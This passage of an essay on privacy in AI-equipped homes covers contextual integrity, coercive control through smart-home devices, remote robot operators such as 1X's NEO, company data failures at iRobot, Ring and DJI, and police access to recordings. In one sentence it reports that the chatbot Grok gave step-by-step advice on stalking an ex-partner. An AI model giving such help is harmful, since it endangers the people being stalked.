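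For half of the learners, the robot spoke its criticism aloud. For the others, it looked around the room, turned its body and screen away from the newcomer, and silently displayed the same criticism word for word. On a seven-point scale, learners rated the robot that used its screen much higher for awareness of privacy (5.8 against 3.4) and higher for social competence (4.9 against 3.5).

They also reported less embarrassment on average (2.8 against 3.9), but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Some were embarrassed by the remarks themselves or by having someone watch them write. The researchers assigned people to the two groups alternately rather than at random, and they didn't measure how much the newcomer could hear or read. So the study shows that people notice and appreciate discreet delivery, but not that it reduces their embarrassment.

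Similarly, Dan's agent could send Ruth's sleep record to her phone or wait until she is alone to share it. Waiting has the same drawback as an automatic guest mode, because the agent has to observe guests to know they are there.

### Disputed, unjust and missing norms

A norm describes what most people accept, which may not be what Ruth accepts. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes this criticism of AI systems that apply contextual integrity, because two people in the same situation may want different things disclosed. Whether a disclosure is appropriate can also depend on its level of detail. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) considers someone who uses an AI agent to tell another person about a friend's recent trauma. This may be acceptable if the account stays general.

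The agent could ask the subject first and use the norm only until she answers. It could ask Ruth once, in private, whether Dan may hear about her bad nights and in how much detail, and then show her the first few reports before sending them. Some facts are about two people. To report that "Ruth called out and Maya went to her", the agent would need Maya's agreement too, or could leave her out of the sentence.

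Ruth's answer may not last. Consent in aged care is rarely a one-time event, according to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), because people's memories decline, staff change and relatives come and go. A 70-year-old woman in the study by Chang and colleagues suggested treating instructions to an agent like a will, which a person has to make while still mentally fit. Ruth could then decide now what Dan should hear if she develops dementia, though she might feel differently by then.

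A more serious objection is that a widely accepted norm can still be unjust. In a survey of American doctors that Donald Oken published in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, and doctors often told a relative instead. By 1979, in a survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues, 97% preferred to tell the patient. An agent that followed the norms of 1961 would have told Dan about Ruth's tumor and kept it from Ruth. Frik and colleagues' results raise a similar worry about Ana. In one of their models, the odds of acceptance were 2.7 times as high in domestic work as in shared housing, and they think the employer's power partly explains this.

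Nissenbaum's theory does allow for criticism of norms. Under it, we presume that an established norm is acceptable, then examine whom it helps and harms, how it affects power, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. A rule that the man who pays the bills may know where everyone is would do badly on all of these. One could object that the verdict then depends mostly on moral judgment, and that is largely true. The five parameters are still useful because they show exactly what is in dispute. For example, Ruth may not mind Dan knowing about her nights, and object only to learning afterwards that he knew.

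There is not yet a norm for disclosing many of the things a home agent infers. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* describes norms for digital assistants as "only just emerging", and comparisons with older situations give conflicting answers. If the agent infers from Ruth's breathing that she may have Parkinson's disease, it resembles a relative who has noticed her slowing down and might well mention it to Dan. It also resembles a laboratory, which would send the result only to Ruth or her doctor.

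Except in emergencies, which need a separate rule, the agent should say nothing about Ruth to anyone else when the norm is unclear and she has not given an answer. Silence can harm her, since Dan might have realized she needed help if he had been told. But silence is usually easier to correct than disclosure, because Ruth can tell Dan later but can't make him forget what he has heard. The agent can still speak to Ruth herself, who can then call her doctor.

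A refusal can reveal information. If the agent tells Dan "your mother slept well" after good nights and "I can't discuss that" after bad ones, he will soon learn that a refusal means a bad night. To keep her sleep private, the agent has to give him the same answer every morning, such as suggesting that he ask her.

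## Coercive control: when the account holder is the threat

An agent that tells Dan to ask his mother about her night assumes that Ruth can safely decline to answer. In some homes, nobody can safely refuse the account holder. Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and rules by which one person dominates a partner or relative. The American sociologist Evan Stark popularized the term in a 2007 book, and controlling or coercive behavior has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026) that the harm builds through repetition, creating fear and taking away the victim's independence. The abuser is most often a man and the victim a woman.

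Suppose Dan looks up what time Maya came home. If he does it once, it is ordinary curiosity, though Maya may find it rude. If they both share their comings and goings, and either could stop without consequences, it is agreed sharing. But if he checks every evening and questions her about each late return, and she now leaves her friends early to avoid the questions, it is coercive control. He would type the same words into the agent in all three cases, and none of them would be hacking, because he has permission to use the system.

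### The Cairns case

Ross and Catherine Cairns lived with their two daughters in a house near Manchester, where a tablet on the kitchen wall controlled the alarm, lights and heating. According to VICE, Ross was an electronics expert and the system's administrator, while Catherine mainly used it for the lights. They separated in 2016, and Ross moved in with his mother. In August 2017, Catherine told her own mother in the kitchen that she no longer loved him. Ross then repeated the conversation to Catherine. He later admitted that he had eavesdropped through the system, although in court he claimed he had connected only to switch lights or adjust the television.

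Catherine turned off the tablet's camera and had an engineer change the password, but the system logged more remote connections that October. A court convicted Ross of stalking and harassment in May 2018. His appeal overturned the stalking conviction but not the harassment conviction. He was banned from contacting Catherine for three years. Leonie Tanczer, who studies technology and abuse at University College London, described the case as one of the first convictions involving connected home devices.

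ELAN, which made the system, saw no sign of a breach. Its spokesman thought the engineer had probably changed the password for the security system but not for the administrator account above it. If so, the product worked as designed, because the person who connected had a valid administrator login.

England's coercive control offense did not fit the case well, because at the time it covered former partners only if they still lived together. Parliament removed that condition with effect from 2023.

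### An attacker who has the password

Engineers who secure a product start from a threat model, which describes who might attack it and what the attacker can do. For a home camera, the usual attacker is a stranger on the internet, and the usual defenses work well. Encryption makes the video unreadable to anyone who intercepts it on its way to the account holder. A password keeps out people who don't know it, and a code sent to the account holder's phone keeps out people who have guessed the password. None of these defenses stops an attacker who is the account holder, because all three are designed to give that person secure access to the video.

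In 2020 Karen Levy and Bruce Schneier described "intimate threats", which come from the people closest to us. These people know the answers to our security questions, can pick up our devices, and may have power over us. In 2018 Diana Freed and colleagues used the term "UI-bound adversary" for an abuser who does harm through a product's ordinary user interface. Such an abuser needs no technical skill, and a home agent makes the abuse even easier because it takes requests in plain speech.

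A stronger login therefore doesn't protect Maya from Dan. It may even hurt her if he leaves, because she would still live in the house but couldn't access its controls.

### What abusers did and what victims tried

Two studies presented at USENIX Security in 2023 collected accounts of this kind of abuse. In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues ran 25,000 Google searches for pages about using smart devices to spy on or harass someone. They found 70,399 pages, filtered them with software, examined 320 by hand and judged 162 relevant. The relevant pages included news stories, posts by victims, and advice for suspicious spouses, and mentioned 32 types of device, seven of which were designed for covert spying.

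The researchers sorted the abuse into four patterns:

- Covert spying uses a hidden device.
- Unauthorized access means getting into a device without permission.
- Repurposing turns a harmless device to a harmful use.
- Intended use needs no such change, because the product already lets the abuser spy or harass when it works as sold.

They consider intended use potentially the most worrying pattern and the hardest to prevent. Use of a home agent can easily fit this pattern. Dan can take Google's sample question about what time the kids got home and replace "the kids" with "Maya".

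The same team also interviewed 20 people from eight American support organizations for *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023). Three were survivors, and 17 were advocates, who help survivors with safety plans, court hearings and practical problems. Together they described 39 instances of abuse.

| What the abuser did | Participants who described it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Tracked the victim with a hidden device | 14 |
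| Spied with a hidden camera | 13 |
| Spied with a camera or baby monitor the victim knew about | 11 |
| Disturbed the home, for example by flickering the lights or changing the temperature | 7 |
| Followed the victim's movements through the records of alarms, garage doors or lights | 5 |
| Kept watching through known cameras after moving out | 4 |
| Monitored data such as viewing history or a calendar | 3 |
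| Blocked the victim from devices or from the house | 2 |

Couples had bought many of the known cameras to keep an eye on a child or a pet, often with the victim's agreement. One abuser learned from a smart speaker when his victim would be at the grocery store, and confronted her there.

Victims usually became suspicious because the abuser knew something he shouldn't have. One survivor looked through a doorbell's settings and found the partner's phone listed as an authorized device, although he had denied having access. When the survivor asked Amazon to separate the doorbell from the partner's account, the company asked for his password. Victims unplugged, reset or destroyed devices, changed passwords, and asked friends, technicians or the police for help. Some only moved a device, which is less conspicuous and preserves evidence. Courts were sometimes more helpful than Amazon had been. At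 one restraining order hearing, the judge asked the abuser for the code to the thermostat he had taken over.

Stephenson and colleagues counted 21 barriers to stopping the abuse. Devices rarely show who did what, so a woman whose heating keeps changing may know who is responsible but can't prove it. About half the participants warned that an abuser could notice any change a victim makes and might retaliate. Some victims therefore left the devices in place and were careful about what they said at home. Police helped one woman remove a tracker from her car, but the abuser kept replacing it, and she found more than ten over several months.

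For *Smart Homes, Smart Harms*, Knittel (2023) interviewed survivors in Michigan and studied posts on a Reddit advice forum. She uses the term "misuse forensics" for the work victims have to do themselves. They suspect a device, weigh the evidence against other explanations, and then decide how to act. Most avoided the police and turned to people they trusted, such as a friend who was good with technology.

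One of the women, whom Knittel calls Maggie, noticed that her former boyfriend contacted her with questions whenever she took their baby out. Eventually her new boyfriend spotted a camera in her home. Her ex had secretly installed it while visiting their son, and told her he had wanted to make sure she and the baby were safe. A worried father might have given the same reason, but worry would not excuse secretly watching her. Even after removing the cameras, Maggie feared it could happen again.

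### How common the abuse is

These studies show what can happen but can't show how often it does. Stephenson and colleagues searched the web specifically for abuse, so the share of relevant pages mostly reflects their search terms. Both sets of interviews were with people who had experienced or dealt with such abuse, and 17 of the 20 people in the USENIX interviews described it secondhand.

The technology-facilitated and economic abuse team at Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, received 967 referrals between April 2025 and March 2026, up 78% from 542 the year before. But some of the increase has nothing to do with devices. In the latest year, 414 of the people referred reported economic abuse, such as a partner forcing them into debt, up from 198. Referrals without any reported economic abuse rose less, by about 61%, from 344 to 553, and greater awareness could explain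 part of that rise.

Refuge reported in an earlier release that most of the team's cases in the first nine months of 2025 involved concerns about hidden microphones or cameras in the home. A concern doesn't confirm that a device was there, though a victim who finds none may still be right. The team's cases are also unusually serious, so they don't represent smart-home users or even abuse victims in general. Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that Refuge rated 56% of its 2025 referrals as high risk.

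Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, reports on a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and advice centers, who estimated that technology had come up in 51% of their recent consultations. German police, who count recorded crimes, reported that the internet played a role in about 13% of partner violence cases.

Smart-home devices accounted for little of this. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) reports how often the survey counted mentions of each method per 100 consultations involving technology. Smart-home devices had 3.2 mentions, compared with 91.2 for abusers' use of victims' accounts and phones, 6.3 for Bluetooth trackers and 2.8 for secretly installed monitoring apps. Because 51% of consultations involved technology, this amounts to about 1.6 mentions of smart-home devices per 100 consultations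 of any kind.

The professionals based their estimates on the previous four weeks, and those with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Some abuse will also have gone unmentioned because victims were ashamed or nobody recognized it. This is particularly true of abuse through smart-home devices, since about half the participants in the American interviews noted that victims may not see the devices as a threat. Even so, phones and online accounts are probably a much larger problem than connected homes.

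The best population-wide evidence covers abuse through technology in general. eSafety cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults, 51% of whom had experienced technology-facilitated abuse. Of these, 37% said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner, which comes to about 19% of all respondents. But the survey didn't isolate smart homes, and it asked about single incidents, so it can't show whether those incidents formed a pattern of control. Nobody has yet measured how often abusers use home agents, which are too new to appear in most of this research.

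### What an agent adds to a camera

A home agent's searchable record lets Dan check weeks of Maya's movements with one question, but he may not even need to ask. A man who would be embarrassed to look up his partner's movements could receive them in an evening summary, along with routine household news. The summary also gives him an innocent explanation for what he knows. Victims in the interviews often discovered surveillance because the abuser knew too much, but Dan could truthfully say he had read it in the summary.

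Inferences about visitors and moods do a different kind of damage. A camera may show Dan a man at the door, but an agent that recognizes faces can tell him that the same man has come three times this month, always while Dan was at work. If it adds that Maya seemed happier afterwards, it also suggests a reason for the visits, even though the man could be a physiotherapist. At the error rates in the best-known radio study, most reports of anger in an ordinary week would be wrong, and in a violent home Maya would suffer for the mistakes. She might also start to control her facial expressions at home.

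A request with an obviously harmful purpose is easier to deal with. eSafety notes that the chatbot Grok reportedly gave step-by-step advice when someone asked how to stalk an ex. A company can train its model to refuse such a request because the purpose is clear from the wording. But Dan can ask about Maya in an ordinary, friendly tone without revealing why he wants to know.

### Four questions from Dan

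Suppose Dan is at work, and Leo is walking home from school with a friend. Dan asks the agent, "Did the kids get home?" He is responsible for Leo, the answer is yes or no, and he would act if it were no. A controlling man could ask this too, but he would learn little about his partner, provided the agent doesn't add that Maya let the kids in.

Next he asks, "When did Maya get home?" He is asking for only one time of day, and may have a good reason, such as planning dinner. But Maya is an adult who doesn't have to account to him for her movements, and he could message her instead. If the agent answers, she won't know that he asked and can't decide how much to tell him.

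Then Dan asks, "How often was Maya late this month, and who came over while I was out?" One reply would cover 30 days and reveal her visitors, and he probably doesn't need it for anything he has to do this evening. The agent could refuse this question and still answer the previous one, but that would protect Maya very little, because Dan could ask every night when she got home and keep his own list.

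Finally Dan asks, "Who did Maya talk to, and was she upset?" To answer, the agent has to identify another person, interpret a conversation or a face, and give Dan a guess about Maya's feelings. If she is afraid of him and has been asking a friend for help, even a vague answer could be dangerous. Violence often gets worse when a victim prepares to leave.

The agent can't tell from Dan's questions or tone whether he is abusive, since a kind man might ask all four questions and an abuser might ask only the first two. But it can tell how much each answer would reveal about another adult. It could answer the first question in most homes. For the second, it could suggest that he ask Maya, unless she has chosen to share her arrival times. It should decline to answer the third and fourth, whoever is asking.

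### Remedies in the product

Giving Maya equal access would solve some problems. She could see what Dan sees, delete a recording, and keep control of the heating if he moved out. But Dan is out for most of the day, so he would still learn far more about her than she would about him. Maya, as well as Dan, would also be able to search the records of Leo, Ruth and Ana's afternoons. And Maya could use her access only if she wasn't afraid to. A partner who controls her money or threatens to take her son can also demand her password.

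A visible log would address the lack of proof. It might show Maya that Dan had asked 14 times this month when she arrived. Some products already keep partial records. The doorbell in the American interviews logged live viewing, but the survivor pointed out that the partner could have deleted the entries before anyone else saw them. To protect Maya, a log has to include questions as well as viewings, and the account holder must not be able to edit it. Such a log could also help her convince other people. Brodie writes that professionals sometimes minimize or disbelieve survivors' accounts of this kind of abuse.

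Separate accounts would let each adult keep a private history and take it with them when they leave. The company would also need a way to transfer the shared devices to whoever stays in the home, without requiring the former account holder's password. The Cairns case shows why a system should display every way to access it in one place. After Catherine had a password changed, Ross could apparently still connect through a different account. According to eSafety, many smart devices lack safety features such as an easily accessible record of everyone with access and signals that a sensor is active.

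In 2020 Lesley Nuttall and colleagues at IBM published five principles for designing technology that resists coercive control. They recommend diverse design teams, which are more likely to foresee misuse, and privacy settings that people can understand and actively choose. Products should collect and share only the data they need, and people with little technical confidence should be able to use them. The remaining principle is to combat gaslighting, manipulating people into doubting their own memory or judgment, by making remote activity obvious, so that a woman whose lights keep flickering can see that someone is causing it.

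The principle about gaslighting works less well for a home agent. When Dan changes the temperature from his office, a message on the thermostat can explain the change. But when he asks the agent what Maya did on Tuesday, nothing in the room changes. Even a recording light would stay dark, because the agent answers from stored descriptions without turning on a camera. The principle about collecting less data would protect her better, because Dan can't get a description that the agent never wrote.

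### A law that cuts off access

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) lets a survivor, or someone acting for her, ask a company that manages accounts for connected devices to end an abuser's access. The company must act within two business days and may not notify the abuser, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. A 2022 federal law similarly lets survivors separate their phone line from an abuser's account.

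The act would have fit Catherine Cairns's situation, because she was living in the house while her husband connected from elsewhere. It would probably do much less for Maya while she lives with Dan. According to a fact sheet from the bill's sponsor, which the California State Senate published while the bill was still under debate, the company must first verify that the abuse took place and that the device is under the survivor's exclusive control. Maya could hardly show that she has exclusive control of a camera that Dan bought and uses every day.

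The ban on notifying the abuser would not stop Dan from noticing that he could no longer see the kitchen. A survivor may therefore want a safety plan in place before she sends the request, even if the abuser has already moved out.

Restraining orders can leave a similar gap. Participants in the American interviews explained that an order may force an abuser out of the home without explicitly requiring him to give up control of its devices. The law worked better in a case elsewhere, where prosecutors brought further charges against a man who got into recordings from the family home's voice assistant while a court order barred him from the home.

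### An agent cannot identify abusers

An agent has no reliable way to tell a controlling partner from a worried one. Suppose 5% of account holders are controlling, and a detector flags 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 account holders, it would flag 45 of the 50 controlling ones and 95 of the 950 others. About two-thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent, and real detectors would probably do worse, because nobody has a trustworthy set of examples to train them on.

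The agent could also mistake the victim for the abuser. If Maya is afraid of Dan, she may ask the agent every afternoon whether he has left work, so that she can send her friend home before he arrives. Her questions would look more obsessive than his. The agent might then cut off the information she relies on to stay safe, or call for help against her.

For these reasons, the agent should decline to report any adult's movements, conversations or moods to any other adult, so that the protection doesn't depend on identifying abusers. A kind Dan would get the same refusal as a cruel one and would have to message Maya instead, which is a small inconvenience. The rule would be harder on families caring for someone with dementia, who may need arrangements that the person made while still able to decide.

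Permission is harder to handle, because an abuser can force a victim to give it. If Maya agrees to share her arrival times, the agent can't be sure whether she did so because she likes having dinner ready when she gets in or because Dan stood beside her while she changed the setting. A reasonable compromise is to let people agree to share less revealing information, such as arrival times, but to offer no setting for reports on a partner's conversations, visitors or moods. Some happy couples would lose a feature they wanted, but they could still tell each other these things themselves.

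### When a log or a refusal is dangerous

Protective features can put a victim at risk. If Dan picks up Maya's phone and sees that she has been reading a log of his questions, he learns that she suspects him. If the log also records her own questions, he may find that she asked for the number of a women's shelter. And if the agent suddenly replies "Maya has turned off sharing", he will know to blame her.

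Existing safety tools have the same difficulty. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* describes Apple's Safety Check, which lets iPhone users review who can see their information and stop sharing it. Its emergency option stops all sharing at once, which may alert the other person. The article also cites the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an international alliance, which warns that removing monitoring software can provoke worse violence and destroy evidence. The Coalition advises making a safety plan first.

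The log should therefore show Maya only what other people asked about her, and opening it should leave no trace that Dan can see. It shouldn't send her alerts, which might light up her phone while he is in the room. She should be able to read it from a device outside the home, perhaps with an advocate. None of this helps if Dan routinely searches her phone and knows that the log exists, so some victims will be safer if they never open it.

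As with Ruth's sleep, the agent's refusals should not vary with the facts. They should be the same in every home, and the agent should attribute them to the product, not to Maya. A company that adds such a rule in an update should announce it publicly and apply it to all customers on the same day. Otherwise, a man who got an answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday may ask his partner what she did to the system.

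## Disclosure to companies, remote workers and the police

An agent that tells Dan nothing about Maya's evenings may still send recordings of them to its manufacturer. Suppose the kitchen camera films her crying and uploads the clip to the company's servers, where a model describes it. If the description is poor, an engineer may watch the clip to find out why. The company may also pay a contractor to label clips like this one and then train its next model on them. Police can demand the clip for as long as the company has it.

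| Where the clip is | What Maya can do about it |
|---|---|
| In the kitchen, before filming | Leave the room or cover the camera |
| In Dan's app | Ask Dan to delete it |
| On the manufacturer's servers | Ask the company to delete it, if the law gives her that right and the company can identify her |
| On a contractor's screen | Very little, since she doesn't know who the contractor is |
| In a trained model's training data | Almost nothing |
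| In a police file | Challenge its use in court, if prosecutors charge her |

Maya loses most of her practical power to object when the camera uploads the clip, because she then has to know that the clip exists and persuade somebody else to act. Training a model on the clip removes most of the power she has left. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), considers it "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on sensitive data.

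### 1X's remote operators

Unlike most smart-home companies, 1X plans for its staff to look into customers' homes routinely, because its NEO robot can't yet do every chore alone. 1X describes NEO on its product page as autonomous by default. When the robot doesn't know how to do a chore such as laundry, the owner can schedule an "Expert" from the company to guide it. The Expert is a remote operator who uses a virtual reality headset.

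The owner approves these sessions in an app, where he sets the times at which an Expert may take control and the tasks the Expert may do, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper also reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects remote workers to do most of the work at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the owner can end a session at any time and that the robot's ears light up blue. But if Dan schedules the laundry for four o'clock, when he is at work, the Expert will see Leo and Ana, who did not approve the session.

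Dan can also operate the robot remotely himself. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, which would give a controlling partner a camera that can follow Maya from room to room. The robot also has a 5G connection, so unplugging the router might not cut off his access.

1X has promised two protections, blurring and no-go zones, but press accounts differ on what they cover. The Robot Report describes the zones as places the robot will never enter. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the zones keep the robot out only while someone is controlling it remotely, so it could still enter a bedroom on its own. Under either version, a zone limits where NEO walks, but not necessarily what it records. The robot has two wide-angle cameras and four directional microphones, so it could probably see and hear much of what happens in a bedroom through an open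 door.

Ynetnews also reports that 1X will blur anyone who doesn't want to appear on video. Blurring Ana's face wouldn't hide her voice or the insulin pen beside her, and an Expert who visits every week would soon recognise her by her clothes. The protection also depends on whether 1X blurs the stored recording or only the Expert's view, which 1X doesn't specify in its published descriptions.

Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale, where the more data an owner gives up, the better NEO works, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Much of the data Dan would give up from his home is about other people.

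Ynetnews reports that the first buyers must agree to let operators see inside their homes. Customers who put down a $200 deposit accept 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which bind them to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). The policy covers names, payments and website visits. Neither document mentions remote operators or people who live with the buyer. Buyers see the full Terms of Sale only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase.

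It is too early to compare these promises with practice. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that deliveries to consumers have started, but in November Koetsier still called the robot "upcoming". In April, 1X was giving priority to its own employees, who test NEO at home, so the first bystanders may well have been their families and guests. It is also unclear how often Experts will be needed. Notebookcheck reported that, as of May, 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

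### Failures at iRobot, Ring and DJI

In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on 15 images that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken in people's homes in 2020. Some showed a young woman on a toilet, and one showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor. Roomba's maker, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays gig workers to label data for training AI. Workers in Venezuela then posted them in private groups on Facebook and other sites.

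iRobot pointed out that these were not ordinary customers' machines. The testers were employees or paid volunteers who had signed agreements, and the robots carried a green sticker warning that they were recording. But the company left it to the testers to keep anything sensitive out of the robot's path, "including children". The boy couldn't have signed an agreement, and it is unclear whether the woman had. About a dozen testers later told Guo that they felt misled. Some had expected software, or at most iRobot's own staff, to look at the images.

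Employees can misuse recordings too. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Ring, the camera company that Amazon bought in 2018. The FTC alleged that Ring had once given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to every customer's videos, whether or not they needed it for their work. Over several months in 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, many of them in bedrooms and bathrooms. A colleague noticed and reported him, but a supervisor at first dismissed the report.

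Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million. It also had to delete videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with any models and algorithms built from them. So a regulator can force a company to discard a whole model even if nobody can extract one person's data from it. The FTC sent the money to Ring's customers as refunds, so a guest filmed by a bedroom camera got nothing.

A 2026 case shows that outsiders can gain access to home robots without much effort. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He found that his machine's credentials also gave him access to about 7,000 others in 24 countries, The Verge reported in February. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes and seen their floor plans. DJI's servers had checked that he was a customer but not which robot was his. DJI fixed the flaw, but people who lived with those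 robots could not know whether anyone had used it before him.

### Training data and insurers

Companies understandably want recordings from real homes, because a robot trained only in a laboratory hasn't dealt with everyday obstacles such as a school bag on the floor. According to TechRadar, 1X uses data from real tasks to make its NEO robot safer and more capable. The company says that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles of customers, and that customers can opt out. In a poll of TechRadar's WhatsApp followers, only 48 of 870 were happy for the robot to train in their homes, though such polls attract people with strong opinions.

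Only the customer can opt out of training. If Dan leaves it switched on, Ruth can stay out of the training data only by staying out of the robot's sight. A fairer default would exclude recordings from training unless every adult who lives in the home has agreed, and would discard any in which a visitor appears.

Data can also pass to a new owner when a company is sold. 1X's policy, which covers its website's data, allows the company to transfer personal information in a sale or bankruptcy. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took it over, and the people whose homes Roombas had mapped had no say in the takeover.

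Insurers have an interest in what a home agent infers, but the best-documented case of companies sharing behavioral data with insurers involves cars. In 2024 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that General Motors had been passing records of customers' braking and speeding to data brokers, who supplied them to insurers. Some drivers learned of this only after their premiums rose. The FTC later moved to ban GM from sharing such data with consumer reporting agencies for five years.

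American health insurers generally can't charge people more for being ill, but companies that sell long-term care insurance can turn them down. Ruth could lose her good driver's discount, and a long-term care insurer could also reject her because of an inference that she may have Parkinson's disease, even if the inference was wrong. She might never learn why.

### When police can obtain home recordings

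The leading American case on sensing inside a home began in 1991, when a federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at his home in Oregon. In January 1992, investigators in a car on the street pointed a thermal camera at the building and saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, as powerful grow lamps would make them. A judge issued a warrant based partly on the scan, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

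In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search, which presumptively requires a warrant. The government had argued that the camera detected only heat and revealed nothing intimate. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that it might reveal at what hour "the lady of the house takes her daily sauna and bath", and wrote that all details in the home are intimate. A radar that counts Ruth's trips to the bathroom collects the kind of detail he described.

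However, the Court limited its ruling to technology that is "not in general public use". If millions of homes contain radar sensors, the government could argue that the ruling no longer covers radar. In 2014 a federal appeals court reviewed a search in which police had used a handheld radar that could detect breathing through a wall. It upheld the search for other reasons, but warned that using such devices without a warrant raised "grave" constitutional questions.

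The larger gap is that police may be able to get sensor data from a company instead of collecting it themselves. Under older Supreme Court decisions, people lose much of their constitutional protection for records they hand to a business. The Court limited that rule in Carpenter v. United States (2018), which required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. That year a federal appeals court applied Kyllo to smart electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, and held that the city's own utility conducted a search when it recorded a home's power use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because its purpose was to run the grid, but noted that its answer might change if police had easier access to the data.

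American police get home recordings in three main ways. They can ask the account holder, who may agree to share them. They can serve the company with a warrant. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the company may choose to hand over footage without a warrant or the account holder's consent. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that Ring had done this 11 times in the first half of 2022.

Bystanders have the least protection when police ask the account holder for recordings. If officers arrive without a warrant and Dan invites them to search the house, a 2006 Supreme Court decision lets Maya stop them from searching it for evidence against her by being present and objecting. If Dan emails them a month of kitchen recordings instead, her objection generally has no legal effect, although the recordings may reveal far more than a search would.

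A warrant requires a judge's approval, but it can be broad. Politico reported in 2023 that an Ohio man, Michael Larkin, voluntarily gave police some doorbell footage of a neighbor. The police then obtained a warrant for recordings from more than 20 of his Ring cameras, including some inside his home, although he wasn't the suspect. Ring notified Larkin as the account holder, but a company has no comparable way to notify a houseguest.

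Ring's policy on police requests has changed repeatedly. In January 2024 the company closed a tool that let police ask for footage through its Neighbors app. In 2025 it introduced a similar tool with Axon, a police technology company, though owners can ignore the requests. It also planned to work with Flock Safety, which runs license-plate cameras, but cancelled the plan in February 2026 after a public backlash. People who live with a Ring camera can't assume that the policy is the same as when the camera was installed.

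Customers may not know which recordings a company still has. In February 2026 the FBI released images from the Nest doorbell of Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old woman missing from her home in Arizona. She had no active subscription, and investigators at first thought the footage was lost. They recovered it from what the FBI's director called "residual data" in backend systems. Few people would object to that search, but the same systems may hold recordings that other families believe are gone.

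### An agent's written conclusions as evidence

These cases mostly concern footage, but police could search three months of a home agent's descriptions of the kitchen for "argument" or "crying" as easily as Dan can look up when Maya came home. A warrant for "all records" from the account would therefore expose much more of Maya's life than it would if the account contained only clips.

The descriptions may also be wrong. A camera that had described a shotgun as a garden tool could also mistake a rake in Leo's hands for a gun. Suppose police ask a company to search the descriptions from 2,000 homes for a man with a gun, and in 1% of homes the agent has described one where there was none. The search would produce 20 innocent households, and officers might arrive at each expecting an armed man.

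An inference is even more dangerous, because a reader can mistake it for something the camera recorded. "Maya may be hiding something" is based on two late evenings and some tears, but in a police file it could look like a witness's statement. A witness can answer questions about what she saw, but the agent's model may have changed since it wrote the sentence, so asking it again might not recover its reasons.

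In August 2025, a US federal judicial committee published for comment a proposed rule that would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. But the rule would apply in court, and by then a mistaken description may already have led to a search or an arrest. A company that hands over a description should at least attach the clip and label every inference as an inference. If the company has deleted the clip, nobody can check the description, which is a good reason to delete both together.

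### The comparison with a cleaner

Defenders of remote operation argue that a 1X Expert is no worse than a cleaner or a plumber. Families already let strangers into their homes to work, and those strangers see unmade beds and prescription bottles. An Expert can't steal a necklace, and the company can record everything the robot does. The Robot Report has suggested that 1X should embrace the "remote maid" instead of treating it as a stopgap. Ruth might prefer a remote helper to a stranger standing in her bedroom.

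The comparison with a cleaner is reasonable for a single session with a careful Expert, but it is weaker on visibility. When a cleaner comes in, Maya can see who it is and whether the cleaner is looking, and she can close a door or postpone a phone call. NEO has the same body whether software or a person is controlling it, and a different person may be watching through the cameras each week. A blue light helps only people who know what it means. The robot could instead announce aloud that a person is now watching, give that person's first name, and wait for everyone in the room to agree.

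Accountability is more evenly balanced. A family can dismiss a cleaner it distrusts, but may find it hard to prove what she did. 1X could vet its Experts and log every session, which is more supervision than most cleaners get. But Ring also had the means to supervise its staff, and only a colleague noticed the man who was watching women. Maya would need to be able to see the log and complain to someone other than Dan.

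The comparison with a cleaner fails because a remote session can leave a lasting record. A cleaner who sees Maya crying may remember it or tell a friend, but she can't replay it, and police can't search her memory for every other time Maya cried. If a remote session is recorded, labellers, hackers and detectives may later watch it. 1X could make its Experts much more like cleaners by keeping video of their sessions only if everyone in it had agreed, though it would then have less data for training its robots to work without them.

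## Restraint: not observing, not inferring and not storing

If 1X deleted the video of every remote session, nobody could replay Maya crying. But an agent that saw her might already have concluded that she was depressed, and that conclusion could outlast the video. Philosophers disagree about whether a conclusion can wrong the person it is about if nobody else, including that person, ever learns of it.

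### Whether a silent inference can wrong someone

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that nobody violates your right to privacy merely by knowing something about you, but they may violate it by looking or listening. She also thought that you waive the right over anything you leave in the open, even by accident. By that logic, a home agent could infer anything from Maya's entries in the shared grocery order without violating her right to privacy.

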